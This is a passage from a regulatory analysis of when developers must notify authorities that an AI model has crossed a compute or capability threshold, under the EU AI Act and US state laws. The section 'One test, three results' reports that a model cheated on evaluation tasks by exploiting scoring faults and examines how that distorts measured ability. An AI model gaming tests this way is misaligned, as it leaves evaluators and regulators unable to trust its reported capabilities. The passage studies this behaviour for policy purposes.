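The harder cases involve models that finish pre-training below the threshold and cross it later. A company might have a year like this:

- 31 March: pre-training ends at 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- May: a first round of reinforcement learning brings the total to 8.6 × 10^24.
- 15 June: the company launches the model in the EU.
- July and August: it uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to generate synthetic training data.
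- 10 September: managers approve a second round of reinforcement learning on this data, with a budget of 1.2 × 10^24. The forecast total is now 1.07 × 10^25.
- 1 October: the second round starts on 4,096 H100s at 20 per cent utilisation, which do about 7 × 10^22 FLOP a day.
- 8 October: the total passes 10^25.
- 30 October: an engineer adds up the logs.

On the Commission's reading, the notice period most likely starts on 10 September, when the company can foresee the crossing. The notice is then due on 24 September, a week before the second round begins. An investigator might argue that the period started in July if planning documents showed that the company was generating the data for a second round it already expected to run.

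If the company could not have foreseen the crossing, the two-week notice period starts on 8 October at the latest, and the notice is due by 22 October. The engineer's calculation on 30 October doesn't start a new period, and by then the company is at least eight days late.

The company's best defence is that its forecast was only 7 per cent above the threshold. Another acceptable method might have given 9.9 × 10^24, in which case the company would have had to keep monitoring its compute but would not have had to notify in September. I expect a regulator would struggle to prove that only one of these estimates was reasonable.

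The slow pace of this second round makes the crossing harder to date. An error of 5 per cent in the total is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which shifts the estimated crossing date by a week. The full 30 per cent margin is more compute than the whole second round uses.

| Cluster | FLOP a day | Time to cover the 30 per cent margin around 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent | 3.4 × 10^24 | 2 days |
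| 16,384 H100s at 40 per cent | 5.6 × 10^23 | 12 days |
| 4,096 H100s at 20 per cent | 7.0 × 10^22 | 94 days |

The company could also argue that training after the launch doesn't count at all. Recital 111 describes the total as including activities that enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", and this model had been on sale since June, so the total would have stopped for good at 8.6 × 10^24. The Commission rejects this, since it tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's life. It can reply that the October training came before the deployment of the updated version, and that the recital gives examples of what to include without ruling anything else out. The Commission's reading is also more practical, because otherwise a company could launch a weak early version and do the rest of its training afterwards without counting it. Still, a company can rely on the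 recital's wording to argue the point until the Court of Justice rules on it.

### How much compute goes to post-training

Late crossings become more common as developers put more compute into post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Post-training used to take a tiny share of training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the compute for pre-training. In Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one stage of training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training.

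The developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, put about 20 per cent of its compute budget into post-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier. They caution that this is a single case, since other companies with reasoning models had not published comparable figures at the time. The share may well have changed since.

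If post-training takes 1 per cent of total compute, only models with more than 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training can cross the threshold during post-training. If it takes 20 per cent, any model that finishes pre-training between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP will cross it then. Providers with models in that range need a forecast that covers every later stage, including stages they have not yet designed.

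Erben and colleagues proposed that providers need not track small operations in detail if together they make up less than 20 per cent of the total, a figure close to the error in the estimates. The guidelines contain no such exemption. It would reduce paperwork for a model at 5 × 10^25, but near the threshold the untracked compute could decide whether a notice is due.

### When another company modifies the model

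The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model is only an indicative test of whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed number would have treated modifiers of large models more harshly. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications were big enough to meet the test in 2025.

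The modifier first needs the original model's training compute. If the developer has published the number of parameters (P) and training tokens (D), the modifier can estimate it as 6 × P × D. For instance, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If no estimate is possible, the modifier uses a fallback of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) FLOP for other general-purpose models.

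If the original model's training compute is secret, a company might therefore pass the fallback threshold and notify, then learn that its own work used far less than a third of that compute and that the duty no longer applies. The guidelines leave open whether it can then withdraw its notice.

The test also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the second company has used only 31 per cent of the original compute, so it doesn't normally become the provider. The first company is not responsible for the second company's changes, so neither clearly has to notify. The same gap can arise with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative,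 or it could designate the model.

Erben and colleagues would close this gap by adding the two companies' compute together and requiring notice once the combined total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. This would improve coverage, but the second company would again need to know the first company's figure.

It can also be unclear who counts as the modifier. Many customers fine-tune a model through the original developer's online service and never receive the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the original developer is the modifier, the compute used for fine-tuning presumably counts towards the developer's running total, so a customer's project could bring the developer closer to a reporting deadline.

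### Getting more ability from less compute

Some techniques improve a model without adding much to its compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four of them in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* and propose a fix for each. They wrote while the American order was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines, so some of their advice is out of date.

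The first technique Pistillo and Villalobos discuss is fine-tuning. The American order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have stopped just below 10^26, then kept training the model and called it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it uses more than 15 per cent of the original compute. They base this figure on published data on how a model's prediction error falls as compute rises. The error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they look for an improvement of 2 per cent, which takes about 14.4 per cent more compute.

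In the EU this fix would loosen the rule, because the Commission already counts all fine-tuning by the provider. A provider that adds 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to a model at 9 × 10^24 has to notify under the guidelines, but wouldn't under the 15 per cent rule. Pistillo and Villalobos defend a cut-off on practical grounds. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, and most fine-tuning took less than 1 per cent of the original compute. That is a good reason to exempt small modifiers, as the one-third rule now does, but a weaker reason to exempt a large developer that tracks its compute anyway. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved some test results with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute, so fine-tuning with little compute can still change a model a lot.

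The second technique is model reuse, which includes distillation. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller student model for sale. Pistillo and Villalobos propose applying the rules to the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for such models, to 10^24 in the EU. The guidelines instead exclude the teacher's training compute, but count the compute used to generate any non-public training data with the teacher.

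The tenfold figure is an upper limit and looks too high for general use. Some of the evidence concerns the student's size rather than its training compute, and some comes from reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. In the paper's comparison of language models, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, a reduction by a factor of two and a half. Linking the student to its teacher avoids the need for such a number. It would also give a clear date, since the developer knows when it starts distilling.

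Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. If that is right, a company that keeps the teacher in-house must still file a separate notice for it. This would narrow the loophole, but the student would still escape the systemic-risk duties.

Model expansion, the third technique, adds new parameters to a trained model so that the larger version learns faster than it would from scratch. In published experiments, this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. The Commission counts the compute behind the original weights as well as the new training, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into two parts. It does not count the compute that expansion saves. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.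 Because the savings vary so widely, either number would be wrong for many models. A provider would also have to determine which technique it was using before it knew its threshold.

Changing these thresholds would probably require a delegated act. The Commission's priorities for 2026 include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on the news service MLex's account of an internal note.

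The last technique is to use more compute when the model answers a question, for example by having it produce many attempts and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to the model's total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as if it had used 10^26. They admit that this rule may be hard to enforce, and that the cost of each answer may discourage developers from relying on the technique.

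The proposal would also make the crossing very hard to date. A provider can change how much compute a model uses per answer long after training has ended, and can offer different settings to different customers. A model could cross the threshold one day, fall below it the next, and later cross it again for a single customer. A two-week deadline would need a rule about which setting counts, such as the highest one the provider offers.

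## Capability thresholds: when does a test result start the clock?

Article 51 of the AI Act defines the systemic-risk class by a model's "high-impact capabilities" and uses the compute threshold only as a proxy for them. A rule could drop the proxy and start the two-week clock when a model reaches a set level of ability, but someone would then have to determine the day that happened. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and a model that passes a test usually had the ability already.

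### Why no test result starts the EU clock yet

Article 52 ties the duty to notify to the capability condition in Article 51, but the European Commission's guidelines base the duty on compute alone until a delegated act adds other tests. This is fair to providers, who can hardly comply with an unspecified test. But under the same guidelines, a model enters the systemic-risk class, and the heavier duties begin, as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP matched the best available, its provider could therefore have to assess risks and secure the model without having to notify the Commission. In practice the Commission would probably designate such a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act list capability evaluations among the criteria for designation, along with the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

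Article 51 also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" to change the thresholds or to add benchmarks (standard tests with a score) and other indicators. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by late November 2026. Its *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 FLOP and names no benchmark, but an act that only added benchmarks might be a separate document and not appear there. In February 2026, LexisNexis reported that the Commission had "de-prioritised" its work on systemic-risk criteria, although it was uncertain whether that ruled out adopting them that year.

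In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre released six outside studies that provide some scientific groundwork. One is *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, and another covers the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk. The Centre expects the findings to inform policy, but the proposal has no legal force, so it doesn't require providers to run any particular test or report a score.

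The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety and security chapter in the EU's Code of Practice also wanted the Commission to explore capability-based thresholds. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Their statement accompanies the text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

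A list of benchmarks would have to account for a moving standard, because the legal comparison is with the most advanced models of the day. Suppose the best models score 60 on a benchmark when a company starts training, and the company expects its own model to score 65. By the time training ends, a rival's model scores 75. To know in advance whether its model would meet the legal standard, the company would have had to predict its rival's progress as well as its own. A fixed score of 60 would be much easier to apply, but it would become outdated, just as the 10^25 threshold has.

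### Four possible crossing dates

Suppose the Commission did adopt a fixed score, and that a model crosses the threshold when it can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. A company's year might then include four dates that could start the clock. (A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training.)

| Event | Date | Notice due | Who controls the date |
|---|---|---|---|
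| First checkpoint with the ability | 4 May | 18 May | Nobody |
| First test that shows it | 2 June | 16 June | The company, by choosing when to test |
| End of the review of that test | 19 June | 3 July | The company's reviewers |
| Formal decision that the model has crossed | 8 July | 22 July | The company's managers |

The deadlines are more than nine weeks apart. Counting from 4 May would put the company in breach before it had any evidence, so the date is useful only for backdating the safety duties, as the Commission already does with unreported models above the compute threshold.

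The date of the first passing test is the easiest of the four to prove, since testing software normally records when each run happened. But a company can delay that date by not testing. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by having signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they set in advance, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or level of user access. If a legal deadline ran from the first passing test, the regulator would need to set a minimum testing schedule itself, because a company that chose its own trigger points would also be choosing its deadline.

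Starting the clock after the review gives reviewers time to check whether the answers had leaked into the training data, whether the model cheated, and whether it passes again. But outsiders can't easily tell a careful review from a slow one. Starting the clock at a formal decision leaves the clearest record but sets the weakest deadline, because managers can delay the decision by meeting later.

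A sensible rule would probably count the deadline from the first passing test and let the company mark its notice as provisional. If the review overturned the result, the company could withdraw the notice with little harm done. Alternatively, the deadline could run from the end of the review, with the review limited to two weeks. In the example, the notice would then be due no later than 30 June.

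The words "becomes known that it will be met" could bring the date forward again, because developers forecast a large model's scores from those of smaller models. The Commission accepts such forecasts from providers that contest their classification, so a provider would have trouble arguing that forecasts are too unreliable to show that a model will meet the threshold.

### Why tests find crossings late

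A model may fail a test only because the testers did not draw out an ability it has, a step called elicitation. They might have used poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or allowed too few attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, so it could fail a test that allows one attempt and pass one that allows ten.

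Signatories to the code must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements in the model. A company might therefore treat its model as having crossed the 50 per cent threshold once it scores 40 per cent. That is good practice for safeguards, but it creates two possible crossing dates, and a reporting rule would need to specify which one starts the clock.

Gaps between tests add to the delay. If the company tests every six weeks, and the model fails on 21 April and passes on 2 June, the crossing could have happened at any time in between, a period three times as long as the two-week window. A company that saves a checkpoint every week can narrow down the date afterwards by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the period that doesn't contain the change, and repeating. Three extra tests are enough to find the right week if the scores are accurate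 and rise steadily.

They may not be accurate enough. If a model can truly solve half of all tasks of this kind, its score on a sample of 100 has a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

If a model's true success rate is 50 per cent and its test score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, about 95 per cent of its scores will fall between 40 and 60 per cent. If training raises the true success rate by 2 points a week, that range equals ten weeks of progress. Halving the range to five weeks would take four times as many test tasks.

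Companies that test often are also more likely to pass the threshold because of noise. A model that truly solves 45 per cent of tasks has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring 50 or more on a sample of 100. If the company tests it on five separate samples, the chance of at least one passing score is about 64 per cent. Starting the clock at the first pass would give the company a reason to test less. Requiring a second pass on new tasks within a few days would reduce the false-alarm rate from 18 to about 3 per cent, but would add a short delay.

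Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task. Testers then cannot tell how far a model's ability exceeds the test's range until they build harder tasks, which takes time. The first run on the new tasks may show that a model crossed a higher threshold months earlier.

A model's abilities can also change after release without more training. The code treats extra tools and more computation per answer as possible grounds for updating a company's report on a model. Suppose a model solves 38 of the 100 tasks at launch in June. In September, an outside developer publishes software that helps it plan long tasks, and it then solves 55. If the threshold applies to the model with the tools available at the time, the model crossed it in September, and the provider may not have noticed. If the threshold applies to the model with any tools somebody could build,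 the model had crossed it before launch. A workable rule would have to define the tools and computation allowed in the test.

Evidence from real use can reveal abilities that testers missed. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that analysing how people use a released model can support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This evidence is available only after release, which is too late for a regulator that wanted to test the model before launch.

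### One test, three results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces one of the best-known measures of ability, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of its attempts. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

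A model cheats on a test when it gets the marks without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. There are arguments for and against each way of handling this:

- Counting cheating as failure gives no credit for work the model didn't do. It can underestimate a model that could have completed the task honestly but found a shortcut first.
- Counting it as success accepts the score as the program recorded it. It can greatly overestimate the model's ability at the task itself.
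- Leaving out those attempts avoids both errors only if the model cheats about equally on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too good.

If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, the model would be well below it at 11.3 hours and well above it at 71 or 270 hours, even though all three figures come from the same attempts. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, which is close to recent estimates, a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half.

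METR did not regard these June figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The hypothetical threshold and two of the three results exceed that limit. A company that wanted to avoid notifying could choose the strictest scoring and defend its choice in good faith, and a regulator would have no reliable measurement to contradict it.

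Settling the scoring rule before the test is a simple fix for part of this problem. If the notice puts little burden on the company, the rule could reasonably favor the higher result, since a false alarm does less harm than a failure to report. That argument is weaker if crossing the threshold also forces the company to delay a product. However, a scoring rule would not extend the range of the tasks, and a legal threshold should stay within the range that existing tests can measure.

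### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "reached"

OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's top level for cyber ability. On 1 September it declared that the model had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations.

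No law attached a two-week deadline to this threshold. If one had, and the clock had started on 7 August, the notice would have been due on 21 August, 13 days before the release began. If the clock had started on 1 September, the notice would have been due on 15 September, when customers could already have been using the model for 12 days.

The August announcement alone doesn't establish that Astra was likely to cross the threshold, because a company that puts the chance at 5 per cent also cannot rule it out. Under the standard that the Commission applies to compute, the clock would have started when OpenAI could foresee that Astra was "reasonably likely" to reach the level. That could have been before the August announcement, on the day of it, or on any of the 25 days that followed. Only OpenAI's test results and internal messages could show which day it was.

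The September date is the clearest legally, but a deadline based on it would have given a regulator no guaranteed warning before release. A legislator who wanted early notice could use "cannot rule out" as the trigger, since safety teams can usually say they have failed to rule out a danger before they can confirm it. This trigger would also cover some models that turn out to be below the threshold.

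Companies might respond by wording their conclusions more cautiously. OpenAI made its August announcement voluntarily, but if such a statement started a legal deadline, a company's lawyers might remove it. The rule would work better if the deadline depended on whether the company's tests had ruled out the capability, rather than on how the company described the results. A company that hadn't run suitable tests wouldn't have ruled it out, so it couldn't gain time by avoiding them.

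### What companies have promised to tell governments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on an Arabic-language news site. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI also outlined how its safety and security work aligns with the code, as Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported. For models in the systemic-risk class, signatories to the safety and security chapter commit themselves to these dates:

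| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| The company's general safety framework | Within five business days of its confirmation, which must come within four weeks of the compute notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| A report on the particular model | By the time the model goes on the market |
| An updated model report | Within five business days of a confirmed update |
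| A regular update for the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

A company can submit its full model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If any of Astra's first customers on 3 September were in the EU, the full report could have arrived as late as 24 September.

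None of these dates depends on a model reaching a new level of ability. A company must update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities have changed materially. The code gives the company "a reasonable amount of time" to do this after it becomes aware of the problem. The five business days begin only when the company confirms the update. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it offers the new version on the market.

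The companies' own policies have tended to be looser. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind, in its 2025 framework, aimed to share information with the authorities when a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to publish test results for major releases. None of the three companies specified a number of days, and Google DeepMind would itself judge whether a risk was serious enough to report.

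### Forecasts as an alternative to crossing dates

The Code of Practice also contains a way of giving early warning that doesn't require anyone to date a crossing. For each major risk, signatories define a series of systemic-risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A company might define its cyber tiers like this:

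1. The model helps a beginner carry out known attacks.
2. The model finds new weaknesses in ordinary software without help.
3. The model breaks into well-defended systems without help.

If a company's best model is at tier 2, the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds tier 2. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as 20 per cent by September, 60 per cent by December and 90 per cent by the following June. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other providers. After releasing a model, signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information that improves these estimates.

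METR's (2025) template for company frameworks includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers. METR offers the template as an example for companies to adapt, and it does not necessarily reflect METR's view of an ideal framework.

These forecasts reach the AI Office partly because of the compute rule. If the company with 20,000 chips has signed the code and sends its compute notice on 20 February, it must confirm its framework by 20 March and give the AI Office access within five business days. The AI Office would then have a forecast of the models' possible near-term capabilities about two months before training ends on 1 June. The model report later adds some detail, including how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

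A regulator can prepare better with a forecast than with a crossing date. If the AI Office learns in March that a company expects to reach tier 3 by December, it can find cyber experts and build suitable tests during the summer. It doesn't need to know the exact date of the crossing, and a noisy score does little harm because the company can adjust its estimate.

The weaknesses are mostly loopholes. Each company defines its own tiers, and it could set the next one so high that a forecast of "several years" would be accurate but useless. Two companies may also define their tiers differently, which would make it hard for the AI Office to compare their forecasts. And the forecast covers only the first model to exceed the company's highest tier so far. When a second model reaches the same tier, the code requires no new forecast, even if the company plans to offer that model to far more people.

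Forecasts can also go out of date. Signatories must keep the information in their frameworks current, but the code requires a full reassessment only once a year unless they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A company might estimate in January that it will reach tier 3 in two years, get a surprising result in April, and take months to revise its estimate.

A wrong forecast is hard to punish. If the company gave a 20 per cent chance of reaching tier 3 by September and then reached it in August, the forecast may still have been reasonable. The AI Office could judge a company on many forecasts, but a developer that reaches a new tier once or twice a year would take a long time to build up a record.

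A legislator could set a firmer deadline for the forecasts by requiring a company to notify the AI Office within two weeks of a change in its estimate. The rule might apply whenever the company's estimated chance of reaching the next tier within six months rises above 50 per cent. The two weeks would start on a known date, when the company recorded the new estimate, well before anyone had to decide whether a test score proved the ability. A company could still avoid the deadline by keeping its official estimate at 45 per cent, so the AI Office would need to compare that figure with the forecasts the company used in product planning.

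## Rules that time reports by calendar, release or incident

Most rules outside the EU use a compute threshold to decide which developers they cover. They count deadlines from an event that is easier to date than the moment a model crosses the threshold, such as a product launch, the end of a quarter or an accident. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, and none requires a developer to tell the state that a model has passed the threshold. The US federal government had earlier tried to get notice of training runs themselves, but that effort did not last.

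### Federal notice of training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies developing a model above the relevant threshold, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. The duty could therefore begin before training, as it does in the EU, but the order set no deadline in days. The Commerce Department was to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

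In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies report any transaction with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) gives the deadline as 15 calendar days after the transaction, or after the provider learns that it has occurred. The provider, which can see the customer's order but not the model, would have had to judge what the model might be able to do before it was built.

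The AI Act leaves "becomes known" undefined, whereas the American drafters defined knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that a transaction had happened or would happen. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. If a foreign company known for its language models had rented 100,000 top-end chips for three months, the provider could not have postponed the deadline by deliberately avoiding asking what they were for. A similar definition in Article 52 would give the Commission's test of what a provider "can reasonably foresee" a firmer legal basis.

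The cloud proposal's definition of knowledge covered future transactions, but the 15-day reporting period began only after a transaction took place. A provider that learned in February of a run starting at the beginning of March apparently had until the middle of March to report it.

In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security made a second proposal. Developers would report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that were under way or planned within the next six months. They would also report large computing clusters. Covered companies with nothing to report would send a quarterly affirmation instead, according to the summary of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

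The affirmations would have helped with enforcement, because under the quarterly proposal a covered company hiding a large run would have had to sign a false statement. Under the EU rule, a company hiding a large run sends nothing, just like a company that has trained nothing large. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) wanted the quarterly reports to give a more valid picture of safety practices and red-teaming results.

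President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before either proposal became a final rule. The revocation withdrew the instruction to require quarterly reports. The cloud proposal also drew on an order from the last days of Trump's first term, but its duty to report training runs came from the revoked order.

### California: a report at release

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it.

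A hypothetical company approves a training run on 1 December 2026, using 100,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Training starts on 5 January 2027, passes 10^26 operations on 3 February and finishes on 4 April at about 3.1 × 10^26. Staff begin using the model in mid-April, and the company puts it on sale on 15 September.

Under Californian law, this company becomes a frontier developer on 5 January, four weeks before the crossing, because it has started training and intends to exceed the threshold, but it doesn't have to tell anyone. Its first fixed reporting duty is to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, which in this case is 15 September, 32 weeks after the crossing.

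The report must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, the company's website, and a way to contact the company. It doesn't have to state training compute. Readers also can't safely infer from the report's existence that training compute exceeded 10^26, because developers are free to publish similar documents for smaller models.

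Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates, have further duties as "large frontier developers". Their release reports must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and they must publish a framework that defines the capability thresholds they use. A developer that materially raises a threshold must publish the new framework within 30 days. No such deadline applies when a model crosses a threshold, and the public may first learn of the crossing from the release report.

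California defines deployment fairly broadly, as making a model available to any third party for use, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. If GPT-6 Astra exceeded 10^26 operations, its limited launch to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 would have counted as deployment, provided those organisations got access to use the model rather than to test it.

The release trigger works well when a model crosses the threshold after it first goes on sale. Suppose a company sells a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. California counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and a report is due by the day the updated version goes on sale. The company only needs to know whether the total had passed 10^26 by that release, not the exact day it did.

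For models already above the threshold, a new report is due only when the company deploys a "substantially modified" version. Large developers decide in their own frameworks which modifications count as substantial, so they partly control when a new report is due.

California and the EU count compute slightly differently. SB 53 includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention generating synthetic data. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data would be above 10^26 by the EU's method, which counts both, but its developer could argue that it was below 10^26 in California.

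SB 53 also sets a calendar deadline, for large developers only. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, unless they give the office a different reasonable schedule in writing. The office can learn from these summaries that a powerful unreleased model exists. But the summaries cover only assessments the company has carried out, so a company that had assessed nothing would seem to have nothing to send, although it might then be breaking its own framework.

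SB 53's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic release report, as an analysis for the California State Assembly noted, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

The legislature seems to have expected trouble with its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department must consider whether developers could determine before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify this. These two aims may conflict, because a plan is available earlier than a launch but is much harder for an outsider to check.

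### New York and Illinois: registration before training

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations still determines who counts as a frontier developer. A revenue test helps with timing because accountants add up sales for each calendar year and a company's status can change on 1 January.

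The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires release reports and summaries every three months, much as California does. A company that wants a different schedule for the summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

New York added a registration duty, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The company with 100,000 chips becomes a frontier developer on 5 January, when training starts. If it has enough revenue to count as large and does some of the work in New York, it should therefore file by that day. On this reading, the state receives the company's statement before the crossing, even though the law does not require developers to report a crossing.

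The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to describe any model. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A second or third model above 10^26 would not normally require a new filing, so registration gives early warning only of a company's first such model. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

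New York could make registration more like the EU's notice without passing another law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules. If the office required companies to list every training run above 10^26 operations, a new run would be a material change and the company would have to renew its statement. The Act does not set a deadline for that renewal.

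A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. If the company in the example registered only when it released its model, it would be 253 days late and would owe $253,000, or about 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The office would need to know when training began in order to calculate the penalty. For other failures, such as a missing release report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original Act had set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

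Illinois became the third state to adopt this template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its compute threshold again matches that of the revoked federal order (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

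The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, also requires large developers to register and to renew their statements every year. The engrossed bill, an earlier version, set the same daily penalty and maximum fines as New York. As in the other two states, a developer doesn't have to report crossing the threshold.

One Illinois deadline can start close to when a model crosses the compute threshold. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and a company that newly qualifies as large has 90 days before this duty begins. A company could qualify because its revenue rises or because it trains its first model above 10^26 operations.

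Illinois's definition of a frontier developer omits the words "intends to use", which appear in California's and New York's. It covers a developer that "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which the Act defines as one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company might therefore argue that it qualifies only when the total passes the threshold. For a run like the one in the example, that would delay the start of the 90 days by about a month. The words "initiates the training of" favour the earlier date, since they would add little if the company had to finish 10^26 operations first.

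### South Korea, and the prospects of a federal law

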